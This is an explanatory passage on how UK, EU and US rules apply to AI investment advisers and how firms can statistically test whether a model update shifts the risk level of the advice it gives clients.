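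Chris Davies (2026), in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, points out that the FCA regulates activities, not technologies, so an AI that explains an ISA, a tax-free savings account, is only providing information. In the UK, "hold 65% in stocks" may not be regulated advice by itself because it names no particular investment, although it would count as advice about securities in the US. Naming a fund could bring it within the UK rules. A UK service that suggests only a mix of stocks and bonds might therefore fall outside those rules, even though a change in risk attitude would show up most directly in that mix.

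Since April 2026, a regime between the two, called targeted support, has let firms make suggestions to groups of consumers with shared characteristics, without the cost of individual advice.

General chatbots fall outside financial regulation, according to the FCA's March 2026 report on the limits of its remit. Their users do not receive regulated advice and cannot turn to the Financial Ombudsman or the industry's compensation scheme. But the FCA says a language model deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". A purpose-built AI adviser would therefore need an authorised firm behind it.

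Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes the FCA's view of general chatbots. The objection has some force because the FCA relies on what a tool was set up to do, while the legislation defines advice mainly by its content. The legislation is also stricter with unauthorised companies, whose advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment can count as regulated advice even if it is not personal. A chatbot that tells a user to sell one named fund and buy another seems to come close to that description. The FCA's position will probably guide its enforcement, but a court could disagree.

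In a speech on 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer and a member of its board, said AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" and asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail finance, had warned in July that continuous, adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice (Insurance Journal, 2026).

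In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation or help from the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. A disclaimer could correct those beliefs, but users would not learn from it that the chatbot recommends more stocks than it did last month.

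New legislation does not look imminent. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said in October that the regulator would not advocate it, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

### The FCA's November 2026 statement on agentic AI

On 24 November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a statement for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Agentic AI means systems that can take actions, such as moving money or buying a fund, as well as answer questions.

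Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it. In *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, Albu (2026) reports that firms must be able to show they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, in real time and under stress. The statement also refers to the Consumer Duty, which already requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives.

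These expectations are broad enough to cover a change in risk attitude. A firm that knows suppliers replace their models would struggle to argue that a shift after an update was unforeseeable. But the expectations let the firm decide what to measure, so it could document an AI adviser's autonomy thoroughly without testing how much risk the adviser recommends.

Firms also have to consider how customers authorise an agent to act. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that, under the FCA's separate guidance for consumers, customers can either approve each transaction or let the agent act within preset limits. Preset limits share a weakness with the firm's policy band, since an agent can take more risk within either without asking the client.

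The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who send their own AI agents. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. Cho and colleagues found that models show noticeably different risk profiles of their own when they answer a client questionnaire. If a client's agent fills in an advisory firm's questionnaire, the firm could therefore record the agent's default attitude as the client's risk tolerance. Its advice might then be wrong for the client even though it fits the recorded profile.

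Technology providers may need authorisation. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it, because Parliament sets the regulatory boundary. A provider has to look at what its agent does. According to Albu, activities that may require authorisation include financial advice, payment services, financial promotions and credit broking. The FCA acknowledges that the question is harder when a language model relies on personal context, which makes its answers resemble advice.

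Some products will need authorisation at launch and others only later, as they gain new functions. Business Quarter gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information. Its provider would normally notice adding a payment button, but might not notice that a new model had become more willing to tell users which fund to buy, which could also make authorisation necessary. The FCA plans to keep assessing how agentic products change over time, but a provider would be unwise to wait for it to find such a change.

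### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems used for purposes on a high-risk list, which does not include investment advice. The financial uses on the list are judging individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. An AI adviser could become high-risk if it took on one of these jobs, such as deciding whether a client qualifies for a loan to invest with.

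Because investment advice is not on the list, the Act does not impose its duties for high-risk systems on an AI adviser merely because it recommends investments. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release. They also need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes a change they did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system still meets the requirements. If it applied, this last duty could force someone to examine an AI adviser after a major update.

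Some lighter duties do apply. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and the Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Makers of general-purpose models, except some open ones, must also give companies that build on those models up-to-date documentation of their capabilities and limits. This could help a firm learn that its model has changed, though the documentation need not include a measure of risk attitude.

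MiFID II, the EU's investment law, provides the main protection for clients. It treats personal recommendations about financial instruments as investment advice, and under its detailed rules, using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. Under guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority, firms that use automated advice should also manage and record changes to their algorithms. This addresses shifts in risk attitude more directly than anything the AI Act requires of an ordinary AI adviser, although a firm can record only the changes it knows about.

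### Where the US rules leave gaps

The table shows how the three kinds of rule apply to the four arrangements in the US. It assumes that the bank itself gives the advice and that the chatbot's maker is not an investment adviser. In the UK and the EU, the same investment rules on fit and disclosure largely cover advisers, brokers and banks, so the widest gap in coverage there is also for the general chatbot.

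| Who gives the advice | Fit | Disclosure | Model controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered adviser | Fiduciary duty throughout the relationship | Written brochure and a duty to disclose material facts | General compliance policies, with no specific rule on validation |
| Broker | Reg BI, whenever the tool makes a recommendation | Reg BI disclosure by the time of the recommendation | General duty to supervise, with no specific rule on validation |
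| Bank | Fiduciary rules, trust law and a yearly review of accounts it manages | Mainly trust law and the client's contract, with no adviser's brochure | Model risk guidance, if its scope includes the model |
| General chatbot company | No duty to fit the advice to the client | General law against deception | No financial rule |

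## Measuring an AI adviser's risk attitude and detecting a shift

None of these rules specifies how to measure an AI adviser's risk attitude, so a firm that wants to catch a shift has to design its own test. The basic procedure is to ask the old and new versions the same questions many times and check whether their answers differ by more than chance would explain. Choosing the questions is hard because those that isolate risk attitude or optimism are weak evidence of the advice clients will get, while those that ask for the advice itself don't show why it changed.

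### Lotteries with stated odds

In a lottery question, the model chooses between a gamble with known odds and a sure sum, so it doesn't have to forecast anything. The tester keeps the gamble fixed and raises the sure sum in steps. The sum at which the model switches from the gamble is its certainty equivalent.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) used gambles with even odds of paying 50% more or 50% less than their average. A gamble averaging $50,000, for example, would pay $75,000 or $25,000. The model chose between the gamble and each of 41 sure sums, evenly spaced between the two payoffs. It made each choice 50 times, so one gamble took 2,050 questions.

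Even that many questions may barely reveal a shift that matters. Suppose an update lowers a model's coefficient of relative risk aversion from 3 to 2.4. Under Merton's formula, that would move the 58-year-old client from 52% to 65% in stocks. The model's certainty equivalent for this gamble would rise from about $33,500 to $35,700, which is less than two of the $1,250 steps. With a narrower gamble between $60,000 and $40,000, the rise would be only about $550, so a tester needs gambles with widely spread payoffs as well as small steps.

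The test gambles should also involve sums of the size clients invest. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid a $10 gamble and about 15% to avoid a $10 million one. A model's risk attitude can also depend on whose money is at stake. On a gamble averaging 10 tokens, Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.1 when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was the same in both cases.

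The main objection to lotteries is that they may not predict advice. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were capable and consistent enough to score. They compared each model's lottery choices with its advice on 508 real dilemmas, such as whether to pay for retraining and start a new career. The lottery choices did not predict how risky the advice was. With prizes of $10, many models calculated each option's average payoff and chose the higher one. Lotteries with prizes of $1,000 or more separated the models better, but choices in them still did not predict the models' advice.

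Answers to a 30-question survey about risky activities, such as whitewater rafting, did predict it. Most of Anthropic's models were fairly bold on the survey but fairly cautious on the large lotteries, so a tester who used only one of the two could easily misjudge their risk attitude.

Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a case much closer to investment advice. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were nearly risk-neutral in most realistic scenarios, but both were strongly risk-averse when choosing between two funds for a teachers' pension scheme. An update could change how a model treats pensions without affecting how it evaluates lotteries.

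For the same reason, a lottery result isn't suitable for direct use in Merton's formula. Accepting a sure amount 15% below the average payoff of a gamble with this wide a spread implies a risk-aversion coefficient of about 1.1. With a 4% expected excess return and 16% volatility, the formula would then put 142% of the client's savings in stocks, which would require borrowing. A change in lottery answers is good evidence that something about the model's risk attitude has changed, but unchanged answers are weak evidence that its advice is the same.

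### Return forecasts

To measure optimism, the tester asks the AI adviser for a forecast without describing a client or asking it to choose an investment. The question must name a stock index and a safe asset, and ask how much more the index is expected to return per year over ten years, as a simple average and not a compound rate. The tester should also ask for a volatility estimate, since that too affects the share the adviser recommends putting in stocks.

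A forecast can change for good reasons, such as a fall in share prices between two tests. The firm should therefore give both versions of the adviser the same dated market information and turn off web search. It can compare the answers with its own forecast immediately, but it would have to wait ten years to find out which forecast was right.

Asking a model directly may also fail to reveal the forecast behind its advice. It could give a textbook figure of 4% and still recommend portfolios that make sense only at 6%.

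### Allocations for fixed client profiles

The most relevant test is to ask the AI adviser for advice. The tester invents a set of clients, each with an age, savings, income, time horizon, need for cash and completed questionnaire, and asks what share each should hold in stocks. The test should use the whole system, including the firm's instructions and tools, since that is what clients use.

An allocation reflects both optimism and risk attitude, but a second form of each profile can help separate them. In the first form, the adviser uses its own view of the market. In the second, the tester supplies the firm's figures, say a 4% expected excess return and 16% volatility, and tells the adviser to use them. Under Merton's formula, the 58-year-old's results would look like this:

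| Version | Adviser's own forecast | Firm's forecast supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 52% | 52% |
| New, expecting 5% instead of 4% | 65% | 52% |
| New, with risk aversion of 2.4 instead of 3 | 65% | 65% |

This only works if the adviser uses the supplied figures. The tester can check this by raising the supplied return to 5% and seeing whether the recommended share in stocks goes up.

### Default investor profiles

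A simpler approach is to have the model fill in a client questionnaire as if it were the investor. Cho and colleagues used a seven-question form from the broker Charles Schwab, with two questions on time horizon and five on risk tolerance. They gave it to each model 100 times, each time in a new conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave practically the same answers in every run, Llama 3.1 varied somewhat and GPT-4o varied most.

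They then described an investor for the model to play and ran the form another 100 times for each description. These are the average risk tolerance scores, where higher means more aggressive:

| Investor described | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
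| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

All three models responded sensibly to the descriptions, and the stated risk appetite made far more difference than the choice of model. That is reassuring for a firm whose adviser always receives a full client profile. But GPT-4o, the most risk-tolerant model by default, scored below Gemini when the investor was in their 50s, so a firm that compared only the defaults would have misjudged which model was riskier for the 58-year-old. Default profiles are a quick first check, but they can't replace tests with the firm's own kinds of client.

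### Asking the model to describe itself

Asking a model about its risk attitude takes a single prompt and sometimes works. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B to choose risky gambles, following an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. Neither team trained its models to describe themselves. Bozoukov's team then asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, and to rate itself from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). Every answer in their test matched the training, even when they had altered only a small part of one layer.

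The experiment trained the model strongly in one direction, so it does not show that the rating would move if the model's coefficient slipped from 3 to 2.4. A model's description of itself can also lag behind its behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes training a model with 32 billion weights to choose as various invented characters would. The model became good at this before it could accurately report the characters' preferences. If an adviser behaved the same way, its self-description could fail to reflect a shift that had already affected its advice to clients.

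Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, are more sceptical of self-reports in general. They asked models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general". The models also described themselves as better behaved than AI agents in general. None of the tests concerned investment risk, but an AI adviser that calls itself prudent may likewise only be describing how AI advisers are supposed to behave.

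This need not conflict with the survey result, even though a survey is also a kind of self-description. Fish and colleagues asked which of several models gives riskier advice, while Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model knows in which situations it will behave worse. A tester comparing two versions is asking something closer to Fish and colleagues' question, so the survey is worth including. It is not very sensitive, though. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point scale recommended the riskier option only about 5 percentage points more often.

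Self-reports are a poor way to detect steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) steered Claude Opus 4.1 by adding the activations for a concept as it ran. Under the best settings, the model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that four open models often reported such tampering when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards the concept.

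### Inspecting activations

A tester with access to the weights can look for changes inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. They gave an original model and its fine-tuned version the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other and asked the oracle about the difference. The oracle's answers identified training on risky financial advice, although nothing in the prompt mentioned money.

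Training the oracle took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on a newer processor for a model with 70 billion. Many firms could afford this much computing. Access to the weights is a bigger obstacle, because the method needs those of both versions and a firm using a commercial model through the supplier's service does not have them.

The result is also only a description. It might alert a firm to fine-tuning data that nobody had checked, but it doesn't show how many percentage points the training added to a given client's stock allocation.

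### Building a test battery

A test battery for an AI adviser could have 20 client profiles, each in the two forms described above, along with a few lotteries with client-sized stakes, the forecast questions and the 30-question survey. Testers should use the adviser's allocations to judge whether its risk attitude has shifted, and the other parts to help explain why. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists other ready-made tests, including ones for loss aversion and overconfidence.

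A firm needs to test each profile with several wordings, because if it uses only one, it can mistake a new reaction to that wording for a general shift in risk attitude. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Opus 5's certainty equivalent for a gamble averaging 10 tokens moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure sums were presented together or one at a time. The same change had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures show the opposite.)

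The language of the prompt can also matter. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two OpenAI models, both now old, predicted the lottery choices of real people in Hong Kong and Nanjing. The predictions were less accurate when the prompts were in Chinese than in English. A firm that advises clients in two languages should test in both.

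The rest is mostly a matter of keeping everything except the version the same:

- Use the same firm instructions and reasoning settings for both versions. At the lowest reasoning setting, Fish and colleagues' survey no longer reliably predicted the riskiness of written advice.
- Reverse the order of any two options in half the runs.
- Record the adviser's raw recommendation before the firm's policy check corrects it, since the check can hide a shift.
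- Count refusals separately. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of Mikaelson and colleagues' questions 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. If a new version refuses more often for some clients, the average of its remaining answers may move for that reason alone.
- Test the old version while it is still available, because the supplier may withdraw it.

### How many replies a test needs

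An AI adviser may give the same client a different answer each time. Suppose its recommendations for one profile have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a tester queried each version once and got 52% from the old one and 65% from the new one, the tester would have almost no evidence of a shift.

The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of replies needed from each version:

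replies per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (shift)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the stated size. For a 5-point shift, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 225 / 25, or about 142 replies per version. For the 13-point shift from 52% to 65%, it gives about 21.

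Detecting a small shift takes many replies, because halving the size of the shift quadruples the number needed. With only 21 replies per version, the test has about a 19% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. A firm's report of "no significant change" from this test would therefore be weak evidence that the adviser's risk attitude had not shifted.

The standard deviation of 15 points is an assumption, and the firm should measure the real figure in a trial run. If it were half as large, the number of replies needed would fall from 142 to 36. If replies averaging 52% followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, more than two-fifths of them would fall outside the firm's 45% to 70% band. The tester should compare spreads as well as averages, because a version with the same average but a wider spread would treat similar clients less alike.

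If a model gives almost identical answers every time, as Gemini did on the Schwab form, asking the same question another 100 times tells the tester little. The tester should try new wordings and profiles instead.

A firm that tests the current version thoroughly once can test a new version with fewer replies. With 500 stored replies for a profile, it would need only about 83 from the new version to detect a 5-point shift. This assumes that the stored replies still represent the old version, which is doubtful if the supplier can change a model without changing its name.

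### False alarms and thresholds

If a test has a 5% false alarm rate for each profile and the tester checks 20 profiles, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have shifted when none has (assuming the results are independent). Staff who have investigated several false alarms may start ignoring real alarms.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of profiles, so each of the 20 has to pass a 0.25% test. Detecting a 5-point shift then takes about 269 replies per profile and version, up from 142. Mikaelson and colleagues used Holm's method, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest, tests the strongest at 5% divided by 20, the next at 5% divided by 19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It limits false alarms as well as the simplest correction does and never finds fewer real shifts.

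The tester can also compare the versions' averages across all profiles. Twenty replies for each of 20 profiles make 400 per version, enough to detect a general shift of about 3 points. This is the most efficient way to catch a change that affects every profile. The tester can then use the profile-by-profile tests to look for changes that affect only some profiles.

The firm should write down its threshold before anyone sees the results, because otherwise people who want to release the new version can find a reason why a 6-point shift is acceptable. The threshold should depend on what a shift would cost clients. For the 58-year-old with $50,000, a 5-point shift toward stocks means $2,500 more in stocks and an extra loss of $1,000 if the market falls by 40%. A firm might investigate any statistically clear shift of at least 5 points.

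That rule still lets a poor test pass, because a small sample rarely shows anything clearly. A stricter rule requires evidence that any shift is small. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and accepts the new version only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points. With the same spread of 15 points, the tester would need about 155 replies per profile from each version to give an unchanged version an 80% chance of passing. That is only slightly more than the 142 needed for the ordinary test, and a small sample now makes the update less likely to pass rather than more.

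### Long conversations and shifts that affect only some clients

Most of these tests measure one reply to one question, but a client may talk to an adviser for an hour and come back every week. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied longer interactions by having six models play poker in sessions of 100 hands. When each model played only against copies of itself, its style was stable from session to session. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%.

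When the six models played poker against each other, four kept much the same style, but GPT-5.4, the boldest, took more risk, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious, took less. Poker opponents are not clients, so this is only a hint that an adviser's risk attitude could depend on who it is talking to, but it is enough to justify testing conversations as well as single questions.

A tester could script a client who starts with an ordinary request, then says that friends are making money in technology stocks, and later asks to hold more of those stocks. The tester runs the same script on both versions of the adviser and records the recommended share in stocks at the start and end. Each conversation counts as one observation in the sample-size formula, however many replies it contains, because later replies depend on earlier ones.

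An update can also affect only some clients. Suppose it adds 13 points to the stock allocation only for clients who sound confident. If 2 of the 20 profiles sound confident, the overall average moves by 1.3 points, far too little to detect with 400 replies. This is a realistic worry because Wang and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed models' sensitivity to tone much more than their neutral scores.

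Matched profiles are the best way to look for a change in how the adviser treats different kinds of client. The tester writes two profiles with the same finances and questionnaire answers, one for a client who sounds bold and one for a client who sounds nervous, and checks whether the gap between their recommendations has changed from one version of the adviser to the next. Other pairs can differ in age, sex, wealth or language. Detecting a 5-point change in a gap takes about 283 replies for each profile on each version, twice as many as for a single profile, because the change is calculated from four uncertain averages instead of two. Few firms will be able to collect that many replies for every pair, so they should start with the differences most common among their own clients.

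## Checking whether the advice still suits the client

A test battery might show that an AI adviser now recommends 65% in stocks for the 58-year-old client instead of 52%, but it cannot show that 65% is wrong for them. To decide that, a firm has to apply the suitability rules. In the US, the EU and the UK, these rules require the firm to have good grounds to believe that each recommendation suits the client who receives it. What the firm recommended to the same client last month is mostly irrelevant.

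### The rules for US brokers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation best interest* divides a broker's duty of care into three parts. The broker must understand a recommendation's risks, rewards and costs well enough to have reasonable grounds to believe it could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers. The broker must also have reasonable grounds to believe it is in the particular customer's best interest, given their investment profile. For a series of recommended trades, the broker must have reasonable grounds to believe they are not excessive when taken together.

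The investment profile includes the customer's finances, time horizon and need for cash as well as their risk tolerance. A broker therefore has to consider the customer's capacity to bear risk, but Reg BI does not specify how much weight to give it.

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* is an older rule with much the same three parts. It does not apply where Reg BI does. Reg BI covers people who use a recommendation mainly for personal or household purposes, so the older rule now matters mostly for customers such as small charities and family businesses. A broker does not have to check that a recommendation suits the particular customer if that customer is a large institution that can judge the risks and confirms that it is using its own judgement.

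FINRA's rule is more explicit about capacity. A broker may not make a recommendation without reasonable grounds to believe the customer can afford the commitment. In its FAQ on the rule, FINRA describes risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. Under that description, a charity that says it is comfortable with losses but needs the money for next year's salaries would have a low risk tolerance.

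The rule also exempts some general asset allocation models that do not recommend particular securities. To qualify, a model must follow generally accepted investment theory, and the firm must disclose the material facts and assumptions behind it. An AI tool that tells a charity to hold 65% in stocks, without naming a fund, might qualify. But if an update raised the tool's return forecast from 4% to 5% and the disclosure still listed 4%, the firm could lose the exemption. Few US rules on fit depend on the assumptions behind an allocation, as this one does. A language model may not be able to report those assumptions accurately, so a firm would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

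### The duty of care for US investment advisers

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) explains what the fiduciary duty requires and confirms that it applies to automated advisers. The SEC proposed a separate suitability rule in 1994 but never adopted it, and instead treats suitability as part of the adviser's general duty of care.

An adviser must understand a retail client's finances, experience and goals, and must reasonably believe its advice is in the client's best interest. The SEC expects the adviser, in forming that belief, to consider whether it recommends investments only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks". The adviser must also investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information.

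In some cases, the SEC can establish a breach of this duty by proving negligence, without proving that anyone meant to harm the client. Those cases could include a shift in risk attitude that the firm never intended.

According to the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, the standards for brokers and advisers generally lead to similar results. The staff would judge a recommendation objectively, on the facts when it was made, and they expect a firm to compare reasonably available alternatives before recommending anything.

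A portfolio with 52% in stocks is an available alternative to one with 65%. If neither the client's circumstances nor the market has changed since the firm recommended 52%, the firm should be able to explain why it now prefers 65%. This may be the best argument in the US rules against an unexplained shift inside the firm's policy band. But it rests on the staff's view, which is not binding, and the bulletin discusses alternative investments, not alternative versions of an adviser.

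### Applying the tests to the 58-year-old

The table compares three allocations of the client's $50,000 with the firm's 45% to 70% policy band, assuming that everything except stocks holds its value.

| Share in stocks | Amount in stocks | Amount outside stocks | Loss if stocks fall 30% | Inside the firm's band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | $26,000 | $24,000 | $7,800 | Yes |
| 65% | $32,500 | $17,500 | $9,750 | Yes |
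| 78% | $39,000 | $11,000 | $11,700 | No |

An examiner who opened the client's file in June would find a moderate client, a fairly moderate portfolio and a recommendation that complies with the firm's policy, so the advice at 65% would probably pass. At 78%, the firm would struggle to show reasonable grounds for a portfolio its own policy forbids. But if the AI adviser sends its recommendations straight to the client and nobody checks them against the band, the client will receive the 78% recommendation too.

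A recommendation can also fall inside the band and still be unsuitable. Suppose the client has to repay $20,000 of a mortgage next year. With 52% in stocks, the client has $24,000 in other assets, which covers the payment. With 65% in stocks, the client has only $17,500 in other assets and would have to sell $2,500 of stock, possibly just after a fall. A check that matches risk tolerance to a range of allocations would pass both portfolios.

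The reason for the shift affects which duty the firm may have breached. If the adviser raised its return forecast without market evidence, the firm has a poor understanding of the potential rewards. If the adviser became less risk-averse, its forecast may be sound, but nothing in the client's profile supports the extra risk. In both cases, the firm has weaker grounds for recommending 65% than it had for recommending 52%. An examiner would need the earlier recommendation, and probably the results of a test battery, to see this.

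### The rules in the EU and the UK

Article 25(2) of MiFID II requires a firm to ask about a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, and to recommend investments that fit both. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) explain how firms should do this. They apply to advice to hold or sell an investment as well as advice to buy one.

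Firms that use tools such as asset allocation software should have controls to make sure the tools work properly. ESMA considers a tool unfit for purpose if it sorts clients or products into broad classes. A firm that puts every moderate client into one class and accepts anything from 45% to 70% in stocks could face that criticism.

Besides recording changes to its algorithms, a firm should test them regularly and keep a written test plan. It should be able to detect errors in an algorithm and, where appropriate, suspend advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable. The stated aim is to keep suitability assessments consistent, and an adviser that recommends 52% and then 65% to the same client on the same facts does not meet it.

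These guidelines come closer than the US rules to addressing an unannounced shift, but a firm could still argue that 65% is not an error because it remains suitable. ESMA seems to have had systems with written rules in mind, since the documents it asks for include decision trees and decision rules where relevant. A firm with an AI adviser would have to rely much more on testing. The guidelines are not law, but supervisors and firms must make every effort to comply.

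The EU has been trying to revise its investor protection rules through the Retail Investment Strategy. In July, Stepnitzka (2026) warned in *The illusion of the finish line* that much remained to be done, even though the European Parliament's economic committee had approved an agreement. In November, the German research institute SAFE reported that Parliament had rejected an agreement on investor protection, apparently the same one. For now, firms should plan around the existing test.

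The UK kept suitability rules based on MiFID II after it left the EU, so British firms must still consider a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. The FCA has proposed simplifying its rules on pensions and investment advice, as *Suitability rules overhaul* (Quirke, 2026) explains to advisers.

The Consumer Duty requires a firm to examine its customers collectively, which a suitability check on one client does not do. The firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, monitor the outcomes they get and look for groups that fare worse than others. Its board must review the results at least once a year.

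### The same shift across 100,000 clients

Suppose the firm has 100,000 clients like the 58-year-old, each with $50,000 invested, for a total of $5 billion. Raising every client's stock allocation from 52% to 65% would increase their combined stock holdings from $2.6 billion to $3.25 billion. If stocks then fell by 30%, the clients would lose $975 million instead of $780 million. The shift would have added $195 million to their losses, or $1,950 each, though no single recommendation looks wrong.

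The extra stocks would also have a higher expected return. At 4% a year above the safe asset, $650 million would earn an average of $26 million more each year, or $260 per client. Seven and a half years of that average gain would make up for one 30% fall. Some clients might have chosen that tradeoff, but the firm did not ask them, and while the market rose it would have no complaints to alert it.

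If 1,000 human advisers each had 100 of these clients, some advisers would lean towards caution and others towards risk, and their errors would partly cancel out. If a single AI adviser served all 100,000 clients, a shift in its risk attitude could change the advice they all receive in the same direction on the same day.

Reg BI would be difficult to apply to this pattern. A broad stock fund is suitable for at least some customers, and a 65% allocation is defensible for each of them. The provision on a series of trades covers trades recommended to one customer, not single trades added up across many customers, and regulators use it mainly against excessive trading.

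Even an adviser whose advice kept changing would probably not breach that provision. If its recommended stock allocation alternated between 52% and 65% with each monthly update, each client would buy $39,000 of stocks over the year. That is an annual turnover of 0.78 times the account's value, whereas US regulators have often treated a turnover of six times as a sign of excessive trading. Reg BI also does not require a broker to review its tool's past advice, because it imposes no continuing duty to monitor, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes.

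An investment adviser usually has to monitor whether its advice still suits its clients, but it checks each client separately. If it compares a 65% portfolio with a moderate client's profile 100,000 times, it will find the portfolio suitable every time.

An examiner could still argue that the firm lacked a reasonable basis for any of these recommendations. The advice moved by 13 points for clients whose circumstances had not changed, and nobody at the firm could say why. The firm would reply that the test is objective and that 65% was a reasonable allocation however the model arrived at it. The SEC's texts partly support both positions. The examiner's case would be stronger if the firm had ignored a warning, such as a failed test, and weaker if it had tested the update carefully but missed the shift.

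The Consumer Duty fits the pattern best because it requires firms to monitor outcomes across customers. A firm may still choose the wrong outcomes to monitor. If it tracked returns and complaints, the shift would look like an improvement until the market fell. Tracking the average recommended allocation would reveal the shift straight away, but the Consumer Duty does not specifically require this.

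The firm could track the average recommendation with little effort. Suppose 1,000 of these clients receive advice each week, and the recommendations have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The weekly average would then have a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a 13-point jump between two weeks would be obvious, and even a 2-point change would be noticeable. The firm would have to compare clients with similar profiles, since the average can also change when bolder or younger people sign up.

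### What audits of AI advice have found

So far, the example has assumed that the old advice suited the client. Audits of language models give reason to doubt that.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a list of 20 investment products. They varied the clients' age, income, savings, debts and other characteristics almost independently. They fitted a statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's profile, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

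A client's stated risk tolerance was the main predictor of the share the models allocated to stocks. It accounted for about 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o, 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Income made little difference. Ross and Lo conclude that the models base their advice mainly on a client's willingness to take risk and neglect the client's capacity for it. They argue that the advice can therefore be unsuitable even when it matches what the client said.

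Some of this dominance may come from the design. The invented clients were spread evenly over four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive, so tolerance was bound to explain a good deal. But their savings ranged from nothing to about $8 million and their debts from nothing to about $2 million, and these should also matter to a careful adviser. GPT-5.4 took some account of capacity. Liquid assets influenced how much it put in cash and savings more than any other factor, though they accounted for only about 30% of the predictive weight.

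When Ross and Lo required the models to look up current market conditions, all four produced more diversified portfolios, but three of them also gave different clients more similar ones. Risk tolerance remained the main influence on the share invested in stocks, though its weight fell for three models and rose from 54% to 63% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A firm that turns on web search to give its AI adviser fresher information may not realize that this also changes how the adviser uses the client's profile.

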